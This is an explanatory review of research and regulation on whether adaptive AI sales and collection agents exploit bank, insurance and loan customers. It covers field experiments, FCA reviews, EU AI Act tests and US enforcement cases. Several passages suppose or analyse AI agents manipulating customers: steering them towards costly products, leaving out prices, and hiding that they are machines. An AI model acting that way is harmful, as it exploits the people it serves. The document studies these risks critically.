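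*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) can't resolve the dispute either. It pooled the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that the average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations. But only one of the 12 estimates came from a model with personal data, and none came from sales. The result is sometimes relevant to whether a machine can replace a salesperson, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a customer's records would help the machine.

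### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Suppose a message that fits a person's profile persuades 12% of people, a good general message persuades 11%, and a message written for the opposite profile persuades 8%. The fitting message then has an advantage of four percentage points over the mismatched message, but only one point over the general message. Both figures are correct, but only the one-point difference measures what a firm would gain by collecting the data.

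In a conversation, the general version of a sales pitch may soon become personalised. The bookshop chatbots started with no information about a reader, but they could ask what she liked and then make the sponsored book sound like a match. A stored profile should therefore add more to a single e-mail or banner, where the firm cannot ask, than to a conversation in which the customer supplies the same information herself.

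Age, gender and a short personality test reveal only a little about what will persuade somebody. A bank's records show whether a customer pays late, ignores letters or borrows just before payday, which is much closer to the mistakes a seller could exploit. Experiments with personality scores don't test this kind of data. The game with two squares may be a better guide, because its adversary worked from a person's recent choices and responses to rewards.

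The studies also measure different outcomes. Many of the political studies measure opinions that people have held for years, while the bookshop experiment measured a choice between books that people had often never heard of. Any message may be more likely to influence a choice like that, which would also give a personalized message more chance to outperform a generic one. Ratings are weaker evidence than choices, because people can find a message persuasive and still not act on it. Experiments with chatbot sales calls to real borrowers come closer to the decisions that matter in banking.

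A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. If personal data makes an agent ten percentage points more effective with one customer in twenty and makes no difference to the rest, the average gain is half a percentage point. Researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, assuming around half of them accept the offer. The bookshop experiment had about 400 people in each group, enough to detect an average difference of ten points.

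These studies also hold the offer fixed and vary only the words. Like TourMart, they would miss the harm in the two-offer example, which comes from the bank's choice of offer.

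## Field experiments and market data on who loses

In the two-offer example, a bank gives inattentive customers a credit card with a low introductory rate and a high late fee. US card issuers have mailed similar offers to real households. *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?* (Ru and Schoar, 2020) examines who received them.

### Who gets which credit card offer

A card issuer can charge up front, through an annual fee, or later, through late fees, over-limit fees and a high interest rate for anyone who misses a payment. The later charges are called back-loaded. Ru and Schoar studied more than 1.3 million card offers mailed to a representative set of American households between 1999 and 2011 (Agarwal, 2017). They used text-recognition software to extract interest rates, fees and rewards, and recorded each letter's photographs, colours and type sizes. They also recorded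 how prominently each letter stated the back-loaded charges, which an issuer could obscure by moving them to another part of the letter, shrinking the type or using complicated language.

Card offers that relied on back-loaded fees and hid them well were more likely to go to less-educated people. In an earlier version of the paper, Ru and Schoar also found that cards with low introductory rates had more steeply back-loaded fees, while cards that earned air miles went mainly to the most educated people and relied much less on such fees. Educated travellers probably benefited from this sorting, because they got cards that suited them and had few back-loaded fees.

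Education is linked to income and credit history, and a lender may charge a risky borrower more without exploiting her. But risk doesn't explain why the fee is in small type, because a lender that only wanted to cover its losses could state it clearly.

The study's best causal evidence comes from changes in American states' unemployment insurance. When a state raised its benefits, people there became less likely to run out of money after losing a job, while their education and attention to small print presumably stayed the same. Issuers then relied more on back-loaded and hidden fees.

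Suppose, for example, that an inattentive cardholder pays £50 a year in late fees but costs the issuer £500 if she defaults. With a 12% chance of default, the expected loss is £60 and the card isn't worth offering. If better benefits reduce the chance to 8%, the expected loss falls to £40 and the issuer makes £10.

The risk of default had therefore probably been protecting some inattentive people from these offers. A better customer model could remove that protection, because an issuer that knew which inattentive people had secure incomes could send the card only to them. (States may also have raised benefits when their economies were changing in other ways, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial.)

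The letters don't show who accepted the cards or what they paid, so the study measures attempts to sell rather than losses. They also don't show whether staff, a fixed scoring rule or a learning system chose the recipients, so the results aren't evidence about adaptive agents, though they are good evidence that issuers had a reason to treat people differently.

### How insurers charged for inertia

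British home and motor insurers made money from a simpler trait, the tendency to stay with the same insurer. They raised the premium at each renewal for customers who were unlikely to switch, a practice the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator, calls price walking.

A short calculation shows how a model of inertia can set a price. Suppose a year's cover costs the insurer $c$, and a customer renews at price $p$ with probability $r_0 - s(p-c)$. Here $r_0$ is the probability that she would renew at cost price, and $s$ is how much each extra pound lowers it. The insurer's expected profit is $(p-c)\,[r_0 - s(p-c)]$, which is highest at

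$$p^* = c + \frac{r_0}{2s} .$$

Suppose cover costs the insurer £150 and $r_0$ is 0.9. If a customer compares prices, each extra pound might lower her chance of renewing by one percentage point, which makes £195 the most profitable renewal price. If she rarely looks at other insurers, each extra pound might lower it by only 0.3 points, and the most profitable price is £300. Both customers are equally likely to make a claim, so the extra £105 comes entirely from the insurer's estimate of $s$, which it can make by looking at who left after earlier price rises.

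The insurer expects to earn about £20 from renewing the attentive customer's policy and £68 from renewing the inert customer's. If new customers are an equal mix of the two, competing insurers could cut the first-year price by the average of £44, to £106. Someone who switched every year would then get £150 worth of cover for £106, and the customers who stayed would pay the difference. The renewal premium works like the parking charge in the hotel example.

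In 2019 the FCA estimated that about six million insurance customers were losing out because they didn't shop around, according to Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*. Paying the average premium for their risk would have saved them about £1.2 billion a year, or roughly £200 each. Capco's *What Insurers Need to Know About the FCA's New Price Walking Recommendations* gives typical buildings insurance prices of £130 for a new customer and £238 for one who had stayed more than five years.

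Customers who stay with an insurer for years may also be older or have different houses, and either could change the cost of insuring the house. Comparing customers with the same risk deals with most of this problem. The regulator could also look at how firms set their prices, which a researcher with only the premiums could not do. Mondaq (2019) reported that one remedy the regulator considered was to limit insurers' use of a customer's likelihood of switching.

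It is less clear whether insurers mainly overcharged vulnerable people. Mondaq lists age, strong brand preference and poor knowledge of insurance among the factors linked to high prices, and reports some evidence that potentially vulnerable customers paid more for home insurance, but not for motor insurance. Oxera, an economics consultancy, notes in its *GI pricing practices market study* that a third of people who paid high prices had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. This would suggest that vulnerable customers were more likely to be overcharged only if fewer than a third of the remaining customers had such a characteristic.

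Insurers can charge customers who stay far too much and still earn ordinary profits if competition makes them pass the extra income to new customers as discounts. Oxera, which was sceptical of the case against the industry, pointed out that the FCA had found no evidence of excessive profits, but that finding is consistent with harm to the customers who stayed.

Price walking is strong evidence of how a customer model can affect prices, but it doesn't require an agent that learns from each response. An insurer could do it with a formula that staff update once a year.

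### What the ban changed

Since 1 January 2022, the FCA has required home and motor insurers to offer renewing customers a price no higher than the one they would get as new customers. Insurers may still use a customer model to identify people who never switch, but they can't charge them more for staying.

In the invented example, competition would now push both prices towards £150. The inert customer would save £150 at each renewal, and the person who switched every year would pay £44 more. The FCA expected insurers to stop offering unsustainably cheap deals to new customers, but still estimated that customers overall would save £4.2 billion over ten years, £2.5 billion of it on motor insurance. That is about £420 million a year, roughly a third of what the six million people had been overpaying. The saving is probably smaller partly because people who used to get the cheap deals would pay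 more.

The FCA returned to the subject in 2025 with *Evaluation Paper 25/2*, which examined price walking, overall prices, product quality and the cost of switching. HFW, a law firm, reports that the paper found a decline in price walking. The decline is easy to attribute to the rule, because the rule forbids this link between tenure and price.

The rule's effect on what people pay overall is much harder to establish. Insurance prices were rising in the same years and the rule applied to the whole market at once, so any estimate depends on an assumption about what prices would have been without the rule.

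The rule may also let an insurer try to predict a new applicant's inertia from her age or how she found the firm, and charge her more from the start. But people looking for a new policy usually compare prices, so an insurer has less to gain from this than it had from raising renewal prices.

### A machine that charges more than people do

Automation can also raise prices by removing staff discretion. In Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), either a machine or a person underwrote each loan, deciding whether to lend and on what terms. The loans underwritten by people earned a profit of 26.4%, and those underwritten by the machine in the same month earned about 2.5 percentage points more.

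Part of the gap came from interest rates, which the human underwriters set 0.44 percentage points lower on average. That would save someone who owed $10,000 about $44 in a year. A manager might see the lower rates as a mistake by staff, even though they benefited borrowers. The rest of the machine's advantage may have come from better decisions about whom to lend to, which wouldn't necessarily hurt anyone.

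### What a photograph is worth

All of these firms changed the price or the product. Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues (2010), in *What's Advertising Content Worth?*, tested whether the wording and pictures in a loan offer could matter as much as its price. A consumer lender in South Africa mailed loan offers and randomly varied the advertising content, the interest rate and the deadline for applying at the same time. The researchers could therefore express the effect of a picture as an equivalent change in the interest rate.

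*What's Advertising Content Worth?* reports that three small changes to a loan advertisement each raised demand by about as much as a 25% reduction in the interest rate: including a photograph of an attractive woman, showing fewer example loans, and leaving out any suggested use for the loan.

If a borrower would pay £40 in interest, cutting the interest by 25% costs the lender £10 on every loan, including loans to people who would have borrowed anyway. A photograph costs almost nothing, so a lender would rather attract borrowers with a photograph than with a lower rate, although only the lower rate makes the loan cheaper. It is less clear whether showing fewer examples benefits only the lender, because a simpler letter may help people understand the offer.

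The researchers found it hard to predict which features would work. This limits staff who write advertisements much more than it limits an adaptive agent, which can try many versions and keep whichever brings in the most applications. But the more versions the agent tries, the more likely it is that a useless one will seem to work.

J-PAL, a research network that runs and collects such trials, reports little evidence that pressuring customers with shorter deadlines, a common sales tactic, raised demand for the lender's loans. Demand rose strongly as deadlines lengthened from two to six weeks. The extra time may have helped some people to think the offer over, while others may have run short of money before it expired.

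Random assignment makes the effects on loan demand credible, but the experiment used no customer model. It shows that persuasive details affect people's decisions about their own loans, which the experiments with e-books and imaginary purchases could not show. An increase in borrowing doesn't show who was worse off, because some people may have used the extra loans to avoid a more expensive problem.

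### Text messages about overdrafts

A study at a Turkish bank came closer to showing whether marketing hurt customers, because the bank advertised a clearly expensive product. *Unshrouding* (Alan, Cemalcılar and colleagues, 2017) studied promotions to people with "free" current accounts whose overdrafts charged 60% interest a year, or about 50 lira a month on an overdraft of 1,000 lira.

In a working paper, Alan and colleagues describe a bank that sent text messages to 108,000 existing customers. Some messages advertised a large discount on the overdraft rate, and others mentioned that an overdraft was available without giving its price.

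The discount offer reduced overdraft use, while the message that didn't mention a price increased it. A lower price normally makes people buy more, so the discount offer most likely reduced use by reminding customers that overdrafts cost money. Alan and colleagues conclude that people underestimated this cost and gave it little attention. The offer had a larger effect when the bank combined it with a discount on debit card or automatic payments.

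This field experiment is an example of the hidden prices that Gabaix and Laibson described. When the bank advertised its overdraft discount, it lost income because customers borrowed less and paid a lower rate on what they did borrow. An agent rewarded for overdraft income would soon learn to send the message that left out the price.

Customers who saw the discount probably benefited, but the account data can't confirm this. A customer who used her overdraft less may have spent less, or she may have borrowed from a shop or a relative instead. The bank's staff and the researchers wrote the messages, so the trial tested marketing rather than an agent's choices.

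Neither effect lasted long after the messages stopped. In the three-visit example, the bank profited from offer B because one offer could make a customer permanently inattentive. These text messages apparently had no permanent effect, which suggests that user tampering may be harder with real bank customers than in a simulation that assumes lasting changes. But there were only a few messages, and nobody had tailored them to individual customers, so they are a weak test of what an agent could do over several years.

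### Sales calls from a chatbot

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The caller offered to renew the customer's loan. Both chatbot and human calls followed a tight structure, so the chatbot could not work out an approach for each customer.

INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) reports on a study, published in an INFORMS journal, of a chatbot that sold loans by phone. When the chatbot didn't reveal that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Other customers learned they were talking to a machine at the start of the call, after the conversation or after they had bought the loan.

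Telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%. If 20 in every 100 customers would have bought the loan without being told, only about four would have bought it after being told. Customers who knew were curt with the chatbot and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

Luo and colleagues treat this as a prejudice against a competent machine, and suggest later disclosure to limit the lost sales. That would help sales, but a customer can't use the information if she gets it after she has decided. Being short with an automated sales call, even a competent one, also isn't irrational, because when a human caller has to spend time on a call, the customer at least knows that somebody thought it worth making.

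The study can't show whether disclosure protected the people who then refused from a bad deal or led them to miss out on cheaper or more convenient credit. In the press release, Luo says that chatbots increase consumer welfare because firms can offer products at a lower cost. The experiment compared sales, so it offers no evidence that customers received any of the savings.

The 80% figure may not apply to other kinds of call. In Xu, Dai and Yan's *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (2026), a Chinese freight platform had a chatbot phone 11,000 truck drivers about jobs. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot lowered their response rate by only about 11%, and making the chatbot sound more human raised it. The two percentages don't show that people have become more comfortable with chatbots, because a driver who wants work has a reason to stay on the line that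 a borrower who gets an unexpected sales call lacks, and buying a loan is a much bigger step than responding to a call.

### An automated debt collector

Customers may respond differently when the software is meant to get them to hand over money instead of borrowing more. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a large Chinese online lender that has used AI since 2018 to phone people who are late with a payment. Most of its customers are under 30, and most of its loans charge 24% a year, the legal maximum. The researchers followed more than 22 million late payments for at least a year.

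The AI caller uses speech recognition and a script. It tells the borrower how much she owes, asks her to pay within two hours, and sorts her answer into one of seven categories, each with its own replies. If she asks for more time, it accepts payment by the end of the day. If she says she has no money, it may suggest borrowing from family or friends. It also warns of late fees, a worse credit record and further calls. The script doesn't change as the debt gets older, and the voice is obviously synthetic. The caller follows fixed rules and is much simpler than a language-model agent.

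The way the lender assigned callers made it possible to measure their effect on repayment. The lender permanently gave AI callers nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less remaining, but moved larger debts to human callers by the sixth day. Borrowers who owe 299 and 301 yuan should otherwise be much the same, so a jump in repayment at 300 yuan most likely comes from the change of caller. This comparison is called a regression discontinuity.

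The lender also ran a randomised trial. Each month it included 10% of the larger debts of borrowers who were late for the second time. AI callers handled half of these debts until the fifth day, then human callers took over. Human callers handled the other half throughout.

The table shows how much less the lender had collected when it used AI, as a percentage of the original late payment. The figures give less weight to money that arrived later.

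| Days after the due date | AI callers permanently, debts near 300 yuan | AI callers until day 5, larger debts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

In the randomised trial, the gap reached 12 points on day 5 and fell to 2 points by day 10, after human callers had taken over. The early figures for small debts understate the difference between AI and human callers, because AI callers also handled about 80% of the debts just above 300 yuan on days 2 and 3.

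The later figures for small debts reflect differences in how often collectors called and whom they contacted, as well as whether the caller was an AI or a person. Human collectors phoned two to four times as often as the AI during the first 25 days. From the sixth day, they also contacted more of the parents and colleagues whom borrowers had listed as "emergency contacts". By the tenth day, the share of calls to these contacts was 16 percentage points higher just above the threshold than just below it.

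To measure the effect of the conversation itself more closely, Choi and colleagues looked at the first call that each borrower in the randomised trial answered. AI calls were about half a minute shorter, after adjusting for the time of day, and were 21 percentage points less likely to end in a promise to pay. Borrowers who promised a machine they would pay were also 20 percentage points less likely to pay the same day than those who promised a person. The researchers suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. This is plausible, but the borrowers who made promises to each kind of caller may have differed in other ways.

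### Who lost from the automated calls

The lender lost money by using AI callers instead of people on larger debts. Even after the researchers subtracted the human callers' wages, the AI collected less, and it matched people only on small debts. An upgrade helped the AI collect about 3 points more in the first five days, but human collectors then recovered about 3 points less on the sixth, so the lender ended up with roughly the same amount. The upgraded AI had mostly persuaded borrowers who would have paid a person a few days later.

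Borrowers whom an AI called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Among those called only by humans, 60% missed the next monthly payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those the AI had called first. The gap was still 1.3 points at the twelfth payment. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that contact with a machine alienates people from the company.

The lender's rules could also explain the result. A borrower who started with an AI caller usually got one again if she was late another time. She may have learned that a missed payment brings a call from a machine that is easy to put off, and so had less reason to pay on time. The trial can't separate this explanation from alienation, because each borrower kept the same kind of first caller.

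The researchers checked whether any weak start causes lasting damage. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend initially paid 1.5 points less, and those who first spoke to an inexperienced collector paid 1.1 points less, but both gaps mostly closed within days. Even these callers were far better at collecting than the AI, so the comparison supports, but does not prove, the idea that machines do special damage, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge.

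It is unclear whether borrowers were worse off. Late payment adds interest and a fee of 0.1% a day, and after 90 days the lender reports a default, which can make it harder to borrow elsewhere. But the average late borrower paid extra charges of only 0.7% of the overdue amount, or about 8 yuan on an average payment. Many people may also have found a machine they could ignore less unpleasant than a person who might phone their relatives.

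Some of the human collectors' success came from that pressure. In April 2022 the lender stopped all calls to emergency contacts before the fifth day. The AI's shortfall through day 4 fell from 13.3 points before the change to 9.4 after it. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the fall suggests that embarrassment had helped the human collectors recover more. In the repayment data this appears as better performance, and the harm to the borrower isn't measured.

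For small debts that stayed with AI callers permanently, the long-run shortfall was largest among borrowers with low credit scores and only about 2 points among those with high scores. Choi and colleagues suggest that people with high scores mainly need a reminder, which a machine can provide. They cite work by Roll and Moulton in which automated reminders reduced severe delinquency, which probably helped both the lender and the borrower.

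A lender can also have software decide whom human collectors call. According to Choi and colleagues, Zhou (2024) found that repayment rose when a machine-learning algorithm, rather than collection officers, made this choice. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, the registration of what is probably the same trial, describes 7,839 borrowers whom a collection agency randomly assigned to one method or the other. The same team called both groups, so the difference in repayment should come from the choice of whom to call.

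In this trial, unlike those with the loan letters, overdraft messages and scripted calls, a firm used a model learned from data to choose how to treat each customer. Higher repayment could mean that the algorithm selected people who had forgotten to pay and were glad of the call, or people who would borrow from their parents to make the calls stop.

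## Findings of supervisors, surveys and enforcement cases

Unlike researchers, supervisors can demand a bank's records, question its staff and order it to compensate customers. If adaptive agents were already exploiting many people, supervisors should be among the first to find out. Their public documents contain many warnings about such agents but almost no cases.

### A British review of AI in retail finance

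*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) considers how AI could change British banking, insurance and investment services by 2030. Sheldon Mills was an executive director of the FCA, whose board commissioned the review. He drew on 140 written submissions, many meetings and a survey of 5,026 adults.

Mills expects AI to help customers whom the market now serves badly. Only 9% of people take traditional financial advice, and about £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. Software that compared products at every renewal date and switched customers to better ones would help the people whom insurers used to overcharge for staying.

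He also warns of personalised manipulation. Firms already use defaults, prompts and awkward procedures to influence customers. An AI system could learn which of these work best on each person and adjust them in real time. Mills adds that a commercial assistant may look neutral even though its owner has optimised it for engagement, sales or revenue. It might then play down what a policy excludes, or discourage a customer from switching.

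This describes an adaptive agent whose reward differs from the customer's welfare, but Mills presents it as a possibility and names no firm whose agent has done it. His closest example of documented harm comes from debt advisers, who reported that some clients had first asked a general-purpose chatbot for help and received wrong information. The advisers then had trouble steering them back to a safer course. The wrong information harmed those clients, but nothing suggests that the chatbot gained from it.

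Mills concludes that the regulatory framework is sound but will need adapting as firms and customers delegate more to AI. Most firms that responded agreed, though firms have a reason to prefer rules they already know. Mills himself helped build the main rule, the Consumer Duty, and says he is proud of it.

### What the Consumer Duty requires a bank to measure

The Consumer Duty requires British financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Products must meet customers' needs and give fair value, and customers must get information they can understand and support when they need it. A bank therefore can't defend an offer just by showing that customers accepted it.

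Mills asks how well the Duty works as people hand more over to AI. He describes five roles for the human, from an "operator" who uses AI as a tool, through a "consultant" who decides after the AI makes a recommendation, to an "observer" who only monitors it. He judges that the Duty works well in the first three roles, is harder to apply in the fourth, where the human only approves actions, and is harder still in the fifth. Someone whose agent makes thousands of small decisions may not understand them, and may lose money before noticing.

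The scale is useful for questions of consent but a poor guide to the risk of exploitation. In the e-book experiment, the chatbot steered people who made every decision themselves. Similarly, a bank's customer seems to be in control because she decides whether to click on the home page, but an agent decides what she sees there, and the bank's staff may only be observing that agent.

Mills writes that personalised pricing may make it hard to tell harmless tailoring from "extraction", in which people pay more and get nothing extra. The insurers' extra charge for inertia is clearly extraction, but loans are harder to judge. A lender can justify a high rate by the borrower's risk, and the regulator would have to work out how much of the rate reflects that risk and how much reflects her failure to compare lenders.

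In October 2026 the FCA published examples of how firms were using AI well and badly. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), firms that use AI responsibly test outcomes for customers with different characteristics, check that people understand what they read, and monitor results after launch. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 short case studies. One firm tested AI-assisted wording for complaint replies with customers, who found it clearer. Others simply assumed their AI's output was clear. The publication created no new duties, as Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out.

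How a bank divides up its customers has a large effect on what this kind of monitoring finds. Take the bank that shows a plain savings account to attentive customers, who gain £10, and a credit card to inattentive ones, who lose £30. Suppose half of its customers are vulnerable, and 25% of those are inattentive, compared with 15% of the rest. The average gains are

$$0.75 \times 10 - 0.25 \times 30 = £0 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 30 = £4 .$$

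The gap is £40 between customers who saw the card and those who saw the savings account, but only £4 between vulnerable customers and the others, which might not alarm anyone. A bank should therefore also compare customers by what the agent showed them, preferably with a random group as a baseline.

Many vulnerable customers are also hard to identify. The FCA surveyed 725 firms and 1,500 consumers for *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances*. *Vulnerable customers*, an article by Asthana and Lovegrove for the consultancy Grant Thornton, reports from this work that 58% of vulnerable customers don't tell firms about their circumstances. It also reports that 44% of them have had a bad experience with a financial firm, compared with 33% of customers generally. These figures cover all kinds of service, so they don't show that software was to blame.

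If most vulnerable customers don't tell their bank that they are vulnerable, the bank can compare their outcomes with other customers' only by inferring who they are. It then holds a list of vulnerable customers that a sales agent could use to choose targets. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that used such information well. The firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need a human adviser. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) adds that the FCA warned against relying too heavily on untested language models to spot these signs. A bank that followed both pieces of advice would still have to keep its list of vulnerable customers away from any person or agent rewarded for sales.

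### The November 2026 guidance on agents

On 24 November 2026 the FCA published guidance for banks and technology companies that plan to offer AI agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investments quickly and on a large scale. A bank and its senior managers remain responsible even if they bought the system from someone else. They have to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and how they can control it.

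The guidance also covers customers who send their own agents to the bank. The bank has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments on its instructions. Infosecurity Magazine lists fines, bans on individuals and prosecution among the penalties for firms and managers that break the existing rules.

Clear responsibility matters because a bank then can't blame its supplier's model for a harmful offer. The emphasis on transactions helps less in detecting steering, since a chatbot can steer people without touching their accounts. The FCA also wants AI providers to publish clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information. A disclaimer may stop a customer from trusting a wrong answer, but it won't reveal that the assistant described one loan warmly and another flatly because the first pays commission.

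A company whose agent gives financial advice, promotes financial products or provides payment services may need the FCA's authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology company. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA issued this guidance as Meta launched its agent Muse in Britain. Muse can renew car insurance, chase refunds and shop online, but the British version, unlike the American one, can't see a user's bank balance, investments or mortgage. Meta wants to connect it to British banks after talking to regulators and getting any licences it needs. Until then, it has to model its users without the records that would reveal most about their money.

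General-purpose chatbots are a larger gap, because a tool that gives general information without making a recommendation to the individual is outside financial regulation. Mills told the Financial Times that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up with AI, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). Three months later the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that the FCA would first make full use of its existing powers. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that he thought the boundary of regulation might eventually have to move, but that this was a question for society and Parliament.

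### The European ban, applied to a loan offer

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It took effect on 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or, if higher, 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

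In an invented example, a bank's agent is rewarded for loan income. The agent learns that customers who have been overdrawn for months often accept a very expensive €3,000 loan if the offer arrives just after a card payment has failed and leaves out the total cost. Nobody at the bank told it to look for people in debt. The ban applies only if an authority finds that the offer meets all of the following tests.

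1. **An AI system.** The software has to infer from its inputs how to produce its output. A policy learned from customers' responses does this. A simple fixed rule that staff wrote themselves may not, although it could send the same offer to the same people.
2. **A listed vulnerability.** The Act's preamble mentions extreme poverty. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 add that over-indebtedness can count even if it is temporary, so these customers probably qualify.
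3. **Exploitation.** Lending to somebody in debt isn't enough, because a cheaper loan that replaced her overdraft could help her. This agent profits from the moment when she is most desperate and from her not seeing the cost.
4. **Material distortion, as an aim or an effect.** The bank can't escape by saying that it intended nothing. The authority would still need evidence that the offer seriously impaired people's ability to decide. The best evidence would be a random comparison with customers who got a plain offer that stated the cost.
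5. **Significant harm.** The preamble allows for harm that builds up over time. A single €15 fee would probably fall short, while a loan that leaves somebody unable to pay the rent would probably qualify.

This offer probably breaks the ban. It closely resembles one of the Commission's examples, in which an algorithm directs advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor districts who are in serious financial trouble. But the guidelines aren't binding, and no published decision appears to apply the ban to a bank's offers. So nobody has shown in such a case that an adaptive agent was at fault.

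The list of vulnerabilities doesn't cover much of the exploitation described in earlier sections. A well-paid customer who never reads the terms isn't vulnerable because of age, disability or economic situation, and neither is someone who stays with the same insurer out of habit. The limit has a purpose, because a ban on exploiting any human weakness would be hard to distinguish from a ban on effective advertising. But most customers who lose money through inattention have to rely on other rules.

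Some of those rules are broader. Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, including through websites and apps, and member states were due to apply it from 19 June 2026. Firms may not design or run an online interface in a way that deceives or manipulates customers, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make a free and informed decision. A breach does not require proof of a vulnerability or significant harm. National laws must address at least one of three practices, so the details can vary between countries. The practices are making one choice more prominent than another, asking again after the customer has decided, and making it harder to cancel than to sign up.

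This directive is harder to enforce when the interface changes for every customer, because an inspector who opens the app sees only the version that the agent chose for her. The directive's wording also applies more clearly to a misleading screen than to a fair presentation of a bad product.

The same directive gives people who deal with a chatbot or robo-adviser the right to ask for a human before they sign a contract. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also requires lenders to tell a customer when they have used automated processing of her personal data to personalise an offer. She still doesn't know whether the software tailored the offer to her because the loan suits her or because people like her rarely refuse.

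### The American proposal about conflicts of interest

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule that would have dealt more directly with the agent's reward. Brokers and investment advisers would have had to examine any technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. If a firm's use of the technology in dealing with investors put its own interest ahead of theirs, the firm would have had to eliminate that conflict or neutralise its effect, rather than only disclose it.

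This could have applied, for example, to a robo-adviser whose reward is the client's expected benefit plus the commission on the funds it picks. The firm could have removed the commission from the reward, or shown that including it never changed a recommendation to the client's disadvantage. Showing that would have required testing the software with and without the commission, a comparison missing from many of the experiments described earlier.

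Brokers and advisers objected that the definition was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets. The complaint was fair, because a firm that had to examine every calculation might have given up some useful tools. Supporters replied that investors can't protect themselves by reading about a conflict of interest in software that keeps changing. The experiments with labelled products give some support to that reply, although they tested only a few kinds of label.

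The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with more than a dozen others, and said it would publish a new proposal if it returned to the subject. The withdrawal doesn't show how often such conflicts hurt investors. The SEC had made the proposal as a precaution, without finding that a particular agent had learned to exploit anyone. The proposal wouldn't have covered a bank's credit card offers. Brokers and advisers still have general duties to act in their clients' interest.

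### Cases against finance apps

American authorities have acted against several companies whose software gave customers financial guidance, moved their money or sold them products.

| Company and authority | What went wrong, according to the authority | Amount | Was an adaptive agent at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Digit, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2022 | An algorithm moved too much money into savings and caused overdrafts | $2.7 million fine | Partly. The software misjudged what customers could spare, but there was no finding that it had learned to exploit them |
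| Charles Schwab, SEC, 2022 | A robo-adviser held cash that earned money for Schwab and was likely to lower clients' returns | $187 million | No. Schwab had set the cash levels in advance |
| Credit Karma, Federal Trade Commission, 2022 | The company told people they were "pre-approved" for cards that lenders then often refused them | $3 million | No. The company tested the wording and chose to use it |
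| Brigit, Federal Trade Commission, 2023 | The app promised quick cash advances that many customers couldn't get, and made cancelling difficult | $18 million | No. The case concerned its advertising and design |

The Hello Digit case comes closest to a failure of a customer model. The company's app analysed each customer's current account, estimated how much they could spare and moved that amount to savings. The company guaranteed that this wouldn't cause overdrafts, but since 2017 it had received nearly 70,000 requests to repay overdraft charges. Those charges went to customers' banks, so the company had no reason to cause them. It was careless with customers' money, which is a different fault from exploiting their mistakes.

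Schwab's robo-adviser shows that a firm can steer clients without software that learns about them. Schwab told clients that a disciplined method determined how much cash they held. The SEC found that Schwab's own data showed the cash would lower clients' returns under most market conditions, while an affiliated bank earned interest by lending it out. Schwab settled without admitting or denying the findings. Clients could have had the same loss even if the software had estimated their attitudes to risk perfectly.

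The Credit Karma case comes closest to what an adaptive agent might do by itself. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the company's experiments showed that people were more likely to click on an offer when told they were "pre-approved" than when told they had excellent odds. For many of these offers, lenders turned down almost a third of applicants. A bandit algorithm rewarded for clicks would have run the same comparison automatically and favoured the same wording, unless its reward also took refusals into account.

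### Surveys, and who has an interest in them

Surveys can show what people know and what they find difficult, but customers can't report exploitation they haven't noticed. In the survey for the Mills review, 20% of adults said they would definitely or probably use AI that acted by itself on goals they had set, though most of them had never tried such a product. It is more worrying that only about two in five knew what protection they would have if they used a general-purpose chatbot for financial advice.

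Mills also divided people by how confident they were in using AI and how critically they judged its output. He called 7% "over reliant" because they had little confidence in their own ability but tended to trust what the AI produced. They may be the easiest people to steer, but the survey didn't test whether they made worse decisions.

The Payments Association, a British trade body for the payments industry, has studied how vulnerable customers get on with banks' digital and AI tools. An article in Mondaq by a contributor's firm reports that 59% of adults met the FCA's definition of vulnerability. These people were more than three times as likely as others to abandon a banking or payment task because a tool didn't meet their needs. Many often used such tools, so reluctance to use technology wasn't the problem. They mostly wanted clearer language and an easier way to reach a human.

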